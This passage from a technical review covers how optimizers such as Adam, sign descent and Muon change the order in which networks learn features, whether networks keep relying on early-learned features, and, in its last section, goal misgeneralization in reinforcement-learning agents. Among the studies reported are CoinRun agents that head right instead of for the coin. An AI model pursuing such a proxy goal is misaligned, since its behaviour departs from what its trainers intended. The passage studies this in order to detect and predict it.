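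Sign descent gives the vertical pull the same weight as the horizontal one, however small it is. Neurons with positive output weights that start above the axis end up pointing along $(1, 1)$, and those that start below it along $(1, -1)$. Neurons with negative output weights step alternately up and down while moving left, so they end up pointing left. With a quarter of the neurons in each diagonal group and half pointing left, the output just above the horizontal axis's boundary point is proportional to

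$$\tfrac14(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac12x_1 = \tfrac14(3x_1+x_2).$$

The boundary is therefore $3x_1 + |x_2| = 0$, which is bent, though less than the best boundary. Another theorem in the same paper shows that this boundary gives fewer errors than the straight one for a range of cluster shapes, if the clusters are far enough apart.

The proofs assume unlimited data, two inputs, round clusters and a linear loss, whose gradient doesn't shrink on examples the network already gets right. They cover Adam only without momentum. To study momentum, Vasudeva and colleagues shrank each cluster to a point and let the network's width go to infinity. In that setting, gradient descent also learns a somewhat bent boundary. For the geometry above, their formulas imply that about 15 per cent of the neurons point in diagonal directions under gradient descent, and about 30 per cent under sign descent or Adam with long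 averages.

With finite data, an ordinary classification loss and Adam's momentum, the boundaries still looked clearly different, but test accuracy improved by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 examples than with the full dataset, as the noise formula suggests.

### The same comparison on misleading features

Vasudeva and colleagues then compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on six datasets where an easy feature usually predicts the correct class. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and easy feature where the model is least accurate.

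| Dataset | Easy feature | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | Worst-group accuracy | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | Worst-group accuracy | 67.6% | 77.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | Worst-group accuracy | 65.9% | 71.2% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 62.9% | 66.3% |
| Dominoes (car or truck) | A digit above the photograph | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
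| Boolean features | One input bit | Correlation of recoverable features with the intended rule | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Adam did better on all six datasets. But the difference on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between runs, and Adam's CelebA result varied by about 8 points from run to run. Average accuracy rose slightly on two of the first four datasets and fell on the other two.

The Boolean task is the closest to the theories of learning order. The intended rule is the sign of a staircase over eight bits, and one other bit, the easy one, agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues froze each trained network's features and retrained only the last layer, to see which rules the features could support. Compared with SGD's features, Adam's supported the staircase much better and the easy bit less well (a correlation of 0.36 with the easy bit, against 0.78 for SGD). They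 compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, so the difference does not simply reflect one having trained for longer.

On a two-class Dominoes problem, the network trained with Adam still classified only 14 per cent of the worst group correctly, so it too relied heavily on the digit. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 84.7 per cent for Adam and 71.0 per cent for SGD. Both networks had therefore learned a good deal about cars and trucks that their original output hardly used. When the digit agreed with the label 99 per cent of the time instead of 95, worst-group accuracy before retraining was close to zero with both optimizers.

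The size of Adam's advantage also depends on the settings. In the first four comparisons, which fine-tuned already trained models with large batches, the best values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were 0.5 or practically zero, which makes Adam much closer to sign descent than the usual values do. With smaller batches and the usual values, Adam's advantage shrank to 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.6 on CelebA, but grew to 13 on MultiNLI and 26 on CivilComments. SGD's average accuracy on CivilComments was also much lower in that run, at 73.0 per cent against 83.7, so part of the 26 points reflects poor training in general.

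All these measurements were made at the end of training or at a matched loss. They fit the idea that Adam gives weaker features a better chance to develop, but they can't show whether the network learned the intended feature earlier with Adam, or before the easy one.

### Rare words

There is direct evidence from language that the optimizer changes how fast a network learns different parts of the task. The frequency of the $k$th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/k$ (Zipf's law). With a vocabulary of 10,000, the ten most common words would then make up 30 per cent of a text and all the words after the thousandth 24 per cent, so rare words together matter to the loss even though each one has little effect on it.

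Milligan's thesis includes work he published with Kunstner and other colleagues in 2024. They trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles and sorted the words to be predicted into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest words, while Adam improved on all ten.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose each word always follows its own context, each context has its own input coordinate, and a single layer of weights scores the possible next words. Every gradient for word $k$'s context then has the word's frequency $\pi_k$ as a factor. Under gradient flow, this factor only rescales time, so a word a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach any given loss. Late in training, the loss on word $k$ shrinks like $1/(\pi_k t)$.

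Under sign descent, the frequency drops out. From zero weights, the correct word's score rises at rate $r$ while the other scores fall at the same rate, and with $C$ words the loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + (C-1)\,e^{-2rt}\right)$$

for common and rare words alike. With 10,000 words, it starts at 9.2 and reaches 1 at about $4.3/r$. The order from common to rare has gone, and nothing has replaced it.

The same effect appeared with images when the researchers made the class sizes uneven. They kept the ten original classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each, marked by a small barcode in the corner. Gradient descent almost stopped making progress on the rare half of the data, though it learned that half in a much longer run, while Adam kept improving on both halves. They used the full dataset at each step, so random sampling of rare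 classes can't explain the difference.

They also tried to separate Adam's effect on the length of the step from its effect on the direction. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length closed less of the gap than keeping only the sign of each entry. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped plain gradient descent, which supports the idea that class frequency causes the gap.

Milligan points out that the simplified model favours sign descent because its inputs line up with the coordinates of the weights. The last layer of a language model has a similar alignment, since each word has its own row of output weights and its frequency therefore affects one identifiable set of weights. But each topic that word2vec learns is spread over thousands of words. Adam can therefore bring the learning times of common and rare words closer together without doing the same for broad and narrow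 topics.

### Noise looks like a rare pattern

A pattern that appears in few examples may be a rare word, or it may be an accident of those examples. Both give small gradients, which sign descent enlarges. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, analysed a task where this does harm. Each input has two patches. One contains a signal that gives the class, always in the same coordinate, and the other contains random noise in a few coordinates that vary between examples.

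A small calculation for the value weights shows the problem. Suppose there are 100 examples, each with a signal of size 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates, so that signal and noise are about equally long. Suppose also that no two examples have noise in the same coordinates. All 100 examples contribute to the gradient along the signal, but only one contributes along each noise patch, so the first step of gradient descent changes the response to the signal about 100 times as much as the response to any noise patch. A sign step moves the weight on each of a patch's 100 noise coordinates as far as the weight on the signal coordinate, so it changes the response to the noise about eight times as much as the response to the signal.

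Li and colleagues proved the result for stronger noise and a transformer with one softmax attention head, whose query and key weights train separately. They divide training into four stages:

1. The value weights fit the noise, within about two steps in their simulation.
2. The query and key weights line up with each other in their response to noise, by step 10.
3. The accumulated response to noise decides, in effect by majority vote, which way the queries and keys respond to the signal. This takes until about step 40.
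4. Attention from the noise patch to the signal patch falls exponentially towards zero, after which the remaining query and key responses align with the signal.

The training loss then falls exponentially, but the loss on new data stays high. The network learns the noise first, even though the signal is available from the first step and a linear classifier could use it to separate the classes.

Adam went through similar stages in the simulations, but the last alignment in stage 4 did not occur when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were near 1, as they are in normal use. Adam also did poorly on noisy handwritten digits, where gradient descent generalized better at every noise level. The theory covers only inputs with two patches and assumes sparse noise that lies along the coordinates of the weights.

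These results and those of Vasudeva and colleagues have opposite practical implications, but they don't contradict each other. In the cluster task, the direction with the weaker pull holds information about the classes, while in the patch task the rare patterns are noise. Adam treats both alike, so predicting whether it will help requires knowledge of the data.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The aim is to find solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

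Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, applied it to the linear-attention model that learns one principal component per head. Early in learning a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a head's weight $v$ follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v^2 \quad\text{under gradient flow,}\qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v\left(v - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\right)\quad\text{under the new method.}$$

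A theorem shows that the shares of training time spent on different components become more even, as measured by entropy. It concerns the early part of each stage and requires $\rho$ to be smaller than the starting weights. In 25 simulated runs, the drops in loss were also more evenly spaced than under gradient descent.

The equations predict only a slight effect on the components' relative learning times. In an example with eigenvalues of 2 and 1, a starting weight of 0.01, and endpoints of 0.079 and 0.1, the two components take 22 and 90 units of time under gradient flow, a ratio of 4.12. The endpoints follow the theorem's assumption about where early learning ends. With $\rho = 0.0043$, both components take longer, 31 and 128 units, but their order is unchanged and the ratio is 4.09. The ratio can never fall below 4 because $\lambda^2$ multiplies the whole right-hand side in both equations.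 If the simulations show a much larger effect, it must come from something the early-training equations leave out.

The method is also slow. Fine-tuning a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a variant of it took more than six times as long as with AdamW. Gangavarapu and colleagues tried to get a similar effect by changing the data. They used a small model to find the training examples whose loss stayed high, about 38 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, and repeated them during fine-tuning. Accuracy improved with both AdamW and Muon, by up to 18 per cent in relative terms. Repeating the same number of random examples made little difference, and repeating easy ones made results worse. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but they did not measure which features the models learned or when.

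### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, splits the gradient of a weight matrix into singular directions, like the modes in the linear theory, and gives them all the same strength. If the gradient is $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, the idealized update is $UV^\top$. Unlike Adam, which equalizes the entries of the gradient, Muon is unaffected by rotating the coordinates.

For a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and starting weights close to zero, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives an "equal learning" rule. With a suitable unit of time, the learned part of a mode of strength $s$ is

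$$u(t) = \min(t^2, s).$$

This is the sign-descent formula from the two-input example, but it now holds whatever the directions of the modes. For the earlier modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, the half-learning times are 1.41, 1.00 and 0.71. This is the reverse of the order under gradient flow. (With a single output there is only one mode, and Muon would leave the balance between inputs alone where sign descent would change it.)

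*Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) compares all three kinds of update in a transformer that learns facts about subjects and relations, such as a person and their place of birth. When there are more subjects than relations, gradient flow learns what depends on the relation before what depends on the subject. The ratio of the two learning times grows like $\sqrt{S/R}$ for $S$ subjects and $R$ relations. Ignoring constants, this is a factor of ten for 10,000 subjects and 100 relations. Under idealized Muon, the ratio stays bounded as the numbers of subjects and relations grow. Under sign descent, the ratio depends on the token embeddings. Some embeddings give no separation between the two times, some give a large one, and some reverse the order, although all of them are equivalent under the other two methods.

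Noise can also restore the order under Muon. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that Muon's full-batch update discards the gradient sizes that make gradient descent learn modes one after another. With small batches, the update averaged over the noise again depends on the strength of each mode, and greater depth makes the sequence more pronounced. A theory of Muon that ignores batch size can therefore predict parallel learning where a real run would be sequential.

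Most practical evidence suggests that Muon helps with rare or weak patterns. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Muon improved performance on minority classes early in training, and others in which it learned rare classes better than Adam and frequent ones equally well. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) links Muon's advantage to hidden features that use more directions. But more even learning isn't always better. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW in a small language model, but AdamW did better in a small vision transformer.

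### What carries over to Adam

Some orders derived from gradient flow do appear in networks trained with Adam, such as the order of the token groups in the task of Yüksel and colleagues. The basis may explain this, because the matrices for the three groups were random and so every value weight received contributions from all three. A sign step then moves towards each matrix in proportion to its scale on average, as a gradient step would. If each group had its own coordinates, Adam might learn all three together.

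Other predictions need a new rate law even where the order stays the same. Sign descent does not follow the waiting times that grow, logarithmically or in inverse proportion, as the starting weights shrink, or the powers of time that Im and colleagues derived for the first steps of a transformer. With sign steps from zero weights, the output weights move at the first step, the value weights can follow at the second and the attention weights at the third. After that all three grow at the same rate, so a separation that would last many steps under gradient descent lasts only a few.

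For the leap theory, whether Adam changes the order should depend on batch size. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs and its weights all start at about 0.1. Leaving out constants, a term $x_1$ gives its weight a gradient of order 1, an isolated product of three inputs gives each of its weights a gradient of order 0.01, and the noise from a single example is of order 1. With batches of one example, the noise formula makes Adam's average step about 70 times larger for the $x_1$ term than for the product, so the network still learns $x_1$ first. With batches of 10,000, the noise falls to 0.01 and the step is only 1.4 times larger. Gradient descent's average steps would differ by a factor of 100 at either batch size. Training the same small network with Adam at both batch sizes would test this.

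## Does a network keep relying on what it learned first?

Theories of learning order predict which feature a network will learn first, but the finished network may not use that feature. This section distinguishes a feature's *order* (when the network learns it), its *strength* (how much of the network's internal activity varies with it), and the network's *reliance* on it (how much the output depends on it).

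A network can represent a feature strongly without relying on it at all. Suppose that two independent features, $s$ and $c$, each take the value +1 or -1, and that the last hidden layer has two units, with activities $10s$ and $c$. Then $s$ accounts for 100/101, or 99 per cent, of the variance in the layer. But if the output weights are 0 and 1, the output is $c$.

### How researchers measure each one

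Researchers find the order in which a network learns features by testing saved checkpoints on examples where only one feature gives the right answer. They often can't find it from ordinary test data, because the features usually give the same answer there.

Researchers can measure how strongly a network represents a feature by training a small classifier to decode the feature from the network's activity, or by calculating how much of the variance in that activity the feature explains. Successful decoding does not show that the network has learned the feature, because random weights also pass information along. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), a classifier could decode a simple input feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

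Testing whether a network relies on a feature requires an intervention. Researchers can randomize the feature by giving each example the value from another example, or they can make two features point to different answers. Accuracy alone may miss a weaker influence. Suppose the output is $2s + c$, where $s$ and $c$ are each 1 or −1 and both match the label throughout training. The sign of the output always follows $s$, so randomizing $c$ leaves accuracy at 100 per cent. Randomizing $s$ instead lowers accuracy to 50 per cent, as if $c$ had no effect. But the scores are then 3 or −1 for the positive class and 1 or −3 for the negative class, so a random positive example still scores higher than a random negative one 75 per cent of the time. Measures of ranking, such as the AUC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), can detect this influence.

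### Networks that ignored all but the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They call a feature "simple" if its decision boundary needs few linear pieces. In one dataset, each input has 50 coordinates. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. In an image version, every picture shows a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks.

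| Simplest feature | Other features | AUC, simplest randomized | AUC, all others randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Five bands | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five bands | Seven bands | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.53 | 1.00 |

The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. They could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy on the bands when the simple coordinate was missing, and one image network classified 95.4 per cent of the photographs correctly without the digits. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and when Shah and colleagues made the starting weights ten times larger or smaller. It also held with Adam, although Adam reduced reliance on easy features in some of the comparisons in the previous section.

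One likely reason is that the simple feature brings the loss close to zero. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.01. With the usual classification loss, an example at that level changes the weights only about a fiftieth as much as it did at the start. Because the features agree on every example, a second feature has no mistakes left to correct.

Longer training wouldn't necessarily change this. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, analysed where training ends for an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network in the rich regime. If gradient flow converges and some technical conditions hold, it reaches the network with the largest margin, which is the one whose lowest score for the correct answer is as high as possible for a fixed total size of weights. They proved that this network uses only the coordinate that a single threshold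 can separate.

This argument doesn't depend on which feature the network learned first. A network can keep using its first feature because training leads to a solution that relies on that feature regardless of the order. The theorem requires the features to be independent within each class. It also requires the classes to be at least two units apart on the simple coordinate, while on each of the other coordinates some examples from opposite classes are at most one unit apart. It therefore doesn't show that a network relies on the simple feature over the others even when that feature is faint.

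Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature less reliable than the others. They added noise to it in 10 per cent of examples, so a rule based on it alone could be at most 95 per cent accurate. The other 49 coordinates each had seven bands and no noise. They tried 180 combinations of settings, with up to 10 million training steps each. The best networks still classified 94.0 to 94.9 per cent of test examples correctly, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple coordinate was randomized.

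These networks had classified 98.4 to 99.9 per cent of the training examples correctly, so they must have memorized most of the blurred ones that the simple rule got wrong. Memorization probably removed the errors from which they would otherwise have learned the bands.

One of these experiments controlled learning order, though none tracked it. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on seven-band features alone, then added the simple coordinate and continued training. The network came to rely on the new coordinate and much less on the bands. Learning the complex features first therefore reduced the bias towards the simple one without removing it.

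### Strength when the network needs every feature

Lampinen and colleagues gave each feature its own output so that the features did not compete. Their main network had four hidden layers and learned an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even). By the end of training, it computed both perfectly on new examples.

The easy feature still explained much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two principal components with the most variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. The easy feature's share of the activity kept growing long after the network had mastered it, most noticeably while it was learning the hard feature.

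To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap in strength between the two features, but the easy feature remained stronger. Part of the remaining gap came from how they measured the hard feature. A network can compute whether a sum is odd from many intermediate patterns, which the standard measure leaves out. When they counted every combination of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared, and sometimes reversed slightly, in networks that had learned the hard feature first. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together. Learning order therefore affects a feature's strength, but the feature's difficulty also affects how strong it appears when measured.

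The size and direction of the gap depended on the network and its training:

| Change | Effect on the easy feature's advantage |
|---|---|
| More layers | Larger |
| More neurons per layer | Little change |
| Smaller starting weights | Somewhat larger |
| Tanh activation | Slightly smaller |
| Another optimizer, without dropout | Similar |
| SGD with dropout | Still present |
| Adam with moderate dropout, trained to convergence | Slightly reversed |
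| Residual network, one coloured shape per image | Reversed |

The reversal with Adam appeared only at convergence. Earlier in training, the easy feature still dominated, even though the network already computed the hard one fairly well. In transformers trained on letter sequences, the biases stayed much the same with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

The residual networks learned colour first and shape last, but represented shape most strongly. When the images also contained two irrelevant objects and each label had only two values, the networks represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. It would therefore be unsafe to infer a network's learning order from how strongly it represents each feature after training.

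A network can rely fully on a feature for the corresponding output even when it represents that feature weakly. Lampinen and colleagues shifted a network's hidden activity along the direction that distinguishes the two values of a feature. This flipped the network's answer for that feature and left its other answer unchanged. The result held for both the easy and the hard feature, but the hard feature needed a smaller shift because its two values lay closer together.

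How strongly a network represents a feature can still influence whether a later system relies on it. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden activity to predict a new label, which both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied more on the easy feature when both features were highly predictive, but used the two equally when both were only weakly predictive.

### First solutions that disappear

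*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer that later replaced its first solution with another. The task is the earlier in-context regression problem with noisy answers, $y \approx w\cdot x$, except that $w$ always comes from a fixed list of $M$ training tasks ($M$ is the task diversity). The network can do well either by applying ridge regression, which works for any $w$, or by memorizing the list and working out which entry fits the examples.

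Suppose there is a single input, the noise variance is 0.125, and the two training tasks are $w = 2$ and $w = -1$. After one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1.5$, ridge regression estimates $w$ as $1.5/1.125 = 1.33$. The memorizing method weights each task by how well it fits the example. The task $w = 2$ gets almost all the weight, so the method's estimate is 2.00. The memorizing method is much more accurate if the sequence comes from one of the training tasks, but ridge regression is better if $w$ is a new value such as 1.4.

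Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights at many levels of task diversity and measured its error on tasks outside the list:

| Training tasks | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Went straight to the memorizing method |
| 6 and 8 | Moved partly towards ridge regression, then to the memorizing method |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then changed to the memorizing method |
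| 182 and 256 | Approached ridge regression, then moved partly away |
| 362 or more | Approached ridge regression and stayed there |

At intermediate diversity, the error on new tasks fell and then rose again while the network continued to improve on its training tasks. A checkpoint from the middle of training would have given the wrong impression of the finished network. (Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from memorized answers to a general rule.)

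Their explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity that changes with the amount of data. In Bayesian statistics, the cost of a solution after $n$ examples is approximately

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n ,$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss and $\lambda$ its complexity. The complexity, called the local learning coefficient, is roughly the number of parameters the solution effectively uses. Carroll and colleagues estimate it from how much the loss rises when they disturb the weights slightly. If the memorizing method has lower loss by $\Delta\ell$ and higher complexity by $\Delta\lambda$, it becomes the cheaper solution once

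$$\frac{\ln n}{n} < \frac{\Delta\ell}{\Delta\lambda} .$$

For $\Delta\lambda = 20$ and $\Delta\ell = 0.1$, this happens at about 1,460 examples. If $\Delta\ell$ is 0.01, it happens at about 19,800. A longer list of tasks delays the change because ridge regression loses less by ignoring the list and because the list becomes more complex to store. With very few tasks, the memorizing method is simpler and more accurate, so ridge regression never has an advantage.

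The measured losses and complexities changed with task diversity broadly as this account requires, although the complexity estimates for the memorizing networks levelled off above 32 tasks. But the formula describes a Bayesian calculation over all possible weights, and no one has shown that gradient descent follows it or how to convert $n$ into training steps. The formula also predicts that networks should always stop using ridge regression eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too little training and limited capacity, and leave the question open.

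In 2023, Singh and colleagues found a similar change in classification. Transformers first used the labelled examples in their input, which is called in-context learning, then gradually switched to labels they had memorized and lost the ability to handle new pairings of items and labels. Later researchers proposed two explanations. In Nguyen and Reddy's model (2024), the network acquires in-context learning faster than it memorizes labels, but a penalty on the weights behind in-context learning can later cause it to fade. Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that in-context learning is at first more accurate for rare classes, and that memory becomes more accurate as the network sees more examples of each class. Changing the penalty could preserve the ability if the first explanation is right, whereas in the second the loss depends on the training data.

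### When more data pays for a more complex rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, published in March 2026, apply a similar trade-off to shortcuts. They treat learning as an attempt to send the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule, then corrects the errors that the rule leaves. The expected cost of a rule $p$ on $N$ examples is

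$$L(p) + N\,D(p) ,$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictor. This leaves out the bits that even the best predictor would need. A rule is "simple" if its description is short.

Suppose three rules are available for recognizing waterbirds:

| Rule | Description (bits) | Extra bits per label | Cheapest when $N$ is |
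|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 | 0.30 | Below 3,600 |
| Shape of the bird | 1,000 | 0.05 | 3,600 to 180,000 |
| Shape plus clues to where each photograph came from | 10,000 | 0 | Above 180,000 |

The learner switches from the background to the shape at $900/0.25 = 3{,}600$ examples, when the better fit makes up for the longer description. Up to that point, more data makes the learner more robust. Beyond 180,000, more data makes it less robust, because it starts to use clues that may fail in photographs from a new place.

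Marty and colleagues tested this account on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was above or below 5, and it could use three clues. The digit's colour was simple but sometimes misleading, its shape was the intended clue, and a column of pixels at the edge contained one of $K$ watermarks that identified the source of the image. Raising $K$ made the watermarks harder to learn. They estimated the description length for each rule at different amounts of training data, and compared the rule with the shortest one to the features the trained networks used. They report that, as the training data increased, the networks moved through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

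The account predicts what networks rely on after training on datasets of different sizes, so it isn't directly a theory of learning order within one run. It estimates the complexity of a rule from how quickly a model learns it over successive examples (prequential coding). Making a prediction therefore requires training runs as well as a description of the data.

The blurred-feature experiment of Shah and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks compress ideally. The simple rule leaves about one bit of uncertainty on 10 per cent of the 40,000 training examples, or 4,000 bits in total, while a seven-band rule leaves none. Both rules need a direction in the 50-dimensional input, and the band rule adds only five thresholds, which by a rough count should take a few hundred bits at most to specify. An ideal compressor would therefore switch to the bands, but the networks didn't.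 The idea can still be right if these networks need far more than 4,000 bits to learn the bands. Its prediction would then depend heavily on measuring how many bits the particular network needs, because a count of thresholds would be misleading.

### What decides whether the first feature lasts

Whether a network keeps relying on what it learned first depends on the remaining loss, the data that separate the features, and the length of training. A two-layer linear network with small starting weights and separate paths for a simple cue and a complex one illustrates how these factors interact. Each cue's contribution to the score starts at 0.001 and grows in proportion to its own size and to the remaining error. At the same size and error, the simple cue's contribution grows twice as fast as the complex one's.

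If both cues are always right, the loss reaches 0.01 when the simple cue contributes about 4.53 and the complex one 0.07. With further training, the complex cue's share falls from 1.5 to 1 per cent by the time the simple cue contributes 10 and the complex one 0.1. The network keeps relying on the simple cue, which it learned first, because that cue doesn't fail on any example.

Now suppose the simple cue is wrong on 5 per cent of examples and the complex cue is always right. The simple cue's contribution levels off near $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, since making it larger would raise the loss on the exceptions. The remaining errors still produce a gradient that increases the complex cue's contribution, about a fifth as large as at the start. That contribution grows until the complex cue determines the answer wherever the cues disagree, although the network never stops using the simple cue entirely.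 With exceptions in only 1 per cent of examples, the gradient is about a twenty-fifth of its initial value, so the complex cue takes over much more slowly and training may stop before it does.

This fits the experiment from the previous section with cars, trucks and digits, where worst-group accuracy was close to zero when the digit agreed with the label 99 per cent of the time. The blurred-feature result doesn't fit, because the calculation gives the network no way to memorize exceptions. A real network can memorize them when it sees the same examples many times, and learning a better feature then no longer reduces the loss. If every example is new, memorizing old exceptions doesn't reduce the loss on the next batch, so longer training is more likely to replace the first feature.

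## What would a prediction about learned goals require?

A learned goal here means the objective that best predicts a trained system's behaviour in situations where candidate objectives would lead to different actions. Goals are harder to predict than features because a system can represent a cue without pursuing it. For example, an agent crossing a maze has to detect the walls, but it doesn't head for them. Two agents could even compute the same features and pursue different goals, if their weights turned those features into different actions.

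Training may also fail to single out one goal. If a coin always lies at the end of a level, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end collect the same reward. To tell the agents apart, researchers have to create situations in which the two goals conflict.

### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning lets an agent act and makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The agents were rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

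They then ran two tests, one with the coin in a random place and one with an end wall that the agent could walk through.

| Candidate goal | Coin moved | End wall permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Makes no clear prediction |
| Reach the end wall | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Walks through the wall |
| What the agent did | Usually went to the end | Walked through all 114 times it reached the wall |

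The first test is evidence against the coin as the goal, but only the second distinguishes the wall from the rightward direction. Langosco and colleagues could choose these tests because they had thought of all three candidate goals. A fourth candidate would also fit the results if it predicted that the agent would walk rightward through the wall.

The agent's internal estimates of reward would have suggested a different goal, which was to reach the wall. Its network had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible.

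Counting coins would also have been misleading, because an agent can pick up the coin in passing. In a rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the randomized levels, and a baseline agent included to estimate how often this happens by chance got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent could have done better because it avoided monsters and lava more often.

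A small amount of contrary data can change the goal. When Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level also collected coins elsewhere. In a maze game, however, agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner still used location as a cue unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training. These experiments measured how much contrary data was enough, but no theory predicted the amounts.

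Later work uses the same method to separate candidate goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores each agent on levels where the intended goal conflicts with a suspected substitute, using the reward for each goal. An agent that scores badly on the intended reward but well on the substitute reward is still competent but pursues the wrong goal, while one that scores badly on both may have lost its ability to play.

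### Predicting preferences from training history

Among recent work, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closest to forecasting goals. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes, in one or two stages of 3 million steps. Each stage rewarded one kind of object, such as a red cross. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

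The agents' choices were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for each object using three quarters of the pairs. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs.

To predict the scores from an agent's training history, they assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its shape and its colour. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level $V$. In a simplified version of their model, in which features don't affect one another, the value of feature $i$ rises by

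$$\Delta v_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,\left(V - v_{\text{goal}}\right).$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's salience, the sum covers the features of the rewarded object, and $v_{\text{goal}}$ is that object's value before the stage begins.

Suppose that $V = 3$ and that the squared salience is 2 for every shape and 1 for every colour. An agent trains first on red crosses, then on red rings:

| Training | Cross | Ring | Red |
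|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

The second stage leaves the value of crosses unchanged. Red is already valuable when this stage begins, so rings gain less than they would have without the first stage. The agent values a red cross at 3.67 and a red ring at 3, so it should choose its first goal about 66 per cent of the time. Swapping the stages reverses this preference. Brown and Young observed the general pattern in real agents. Early values persisted, shared features became more valuable, and existing values limited the growth of new ones.

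The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents. It predicted preferences after two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. A version that ignored the first stage did worse, but a version that used both stages and ignored their order did almost as well as the full model. One likely reason is that in half of the 96 two-stage programmes without distracting objects, the two goals shared neither shape nor colour. For such goals, the simplified model gives the same final values in either order.

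The researchers chose the order of the tasks in this experiment, which is different from the order in which a network learns parts of one task. The saliences come from the behaviour of similar agents, not from the architecture and the data, and may not transfer to other settings. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single architecture.

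### What the forecast needs

A forecast made before the run would need everything in this table:

| Requirement | What researchers have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
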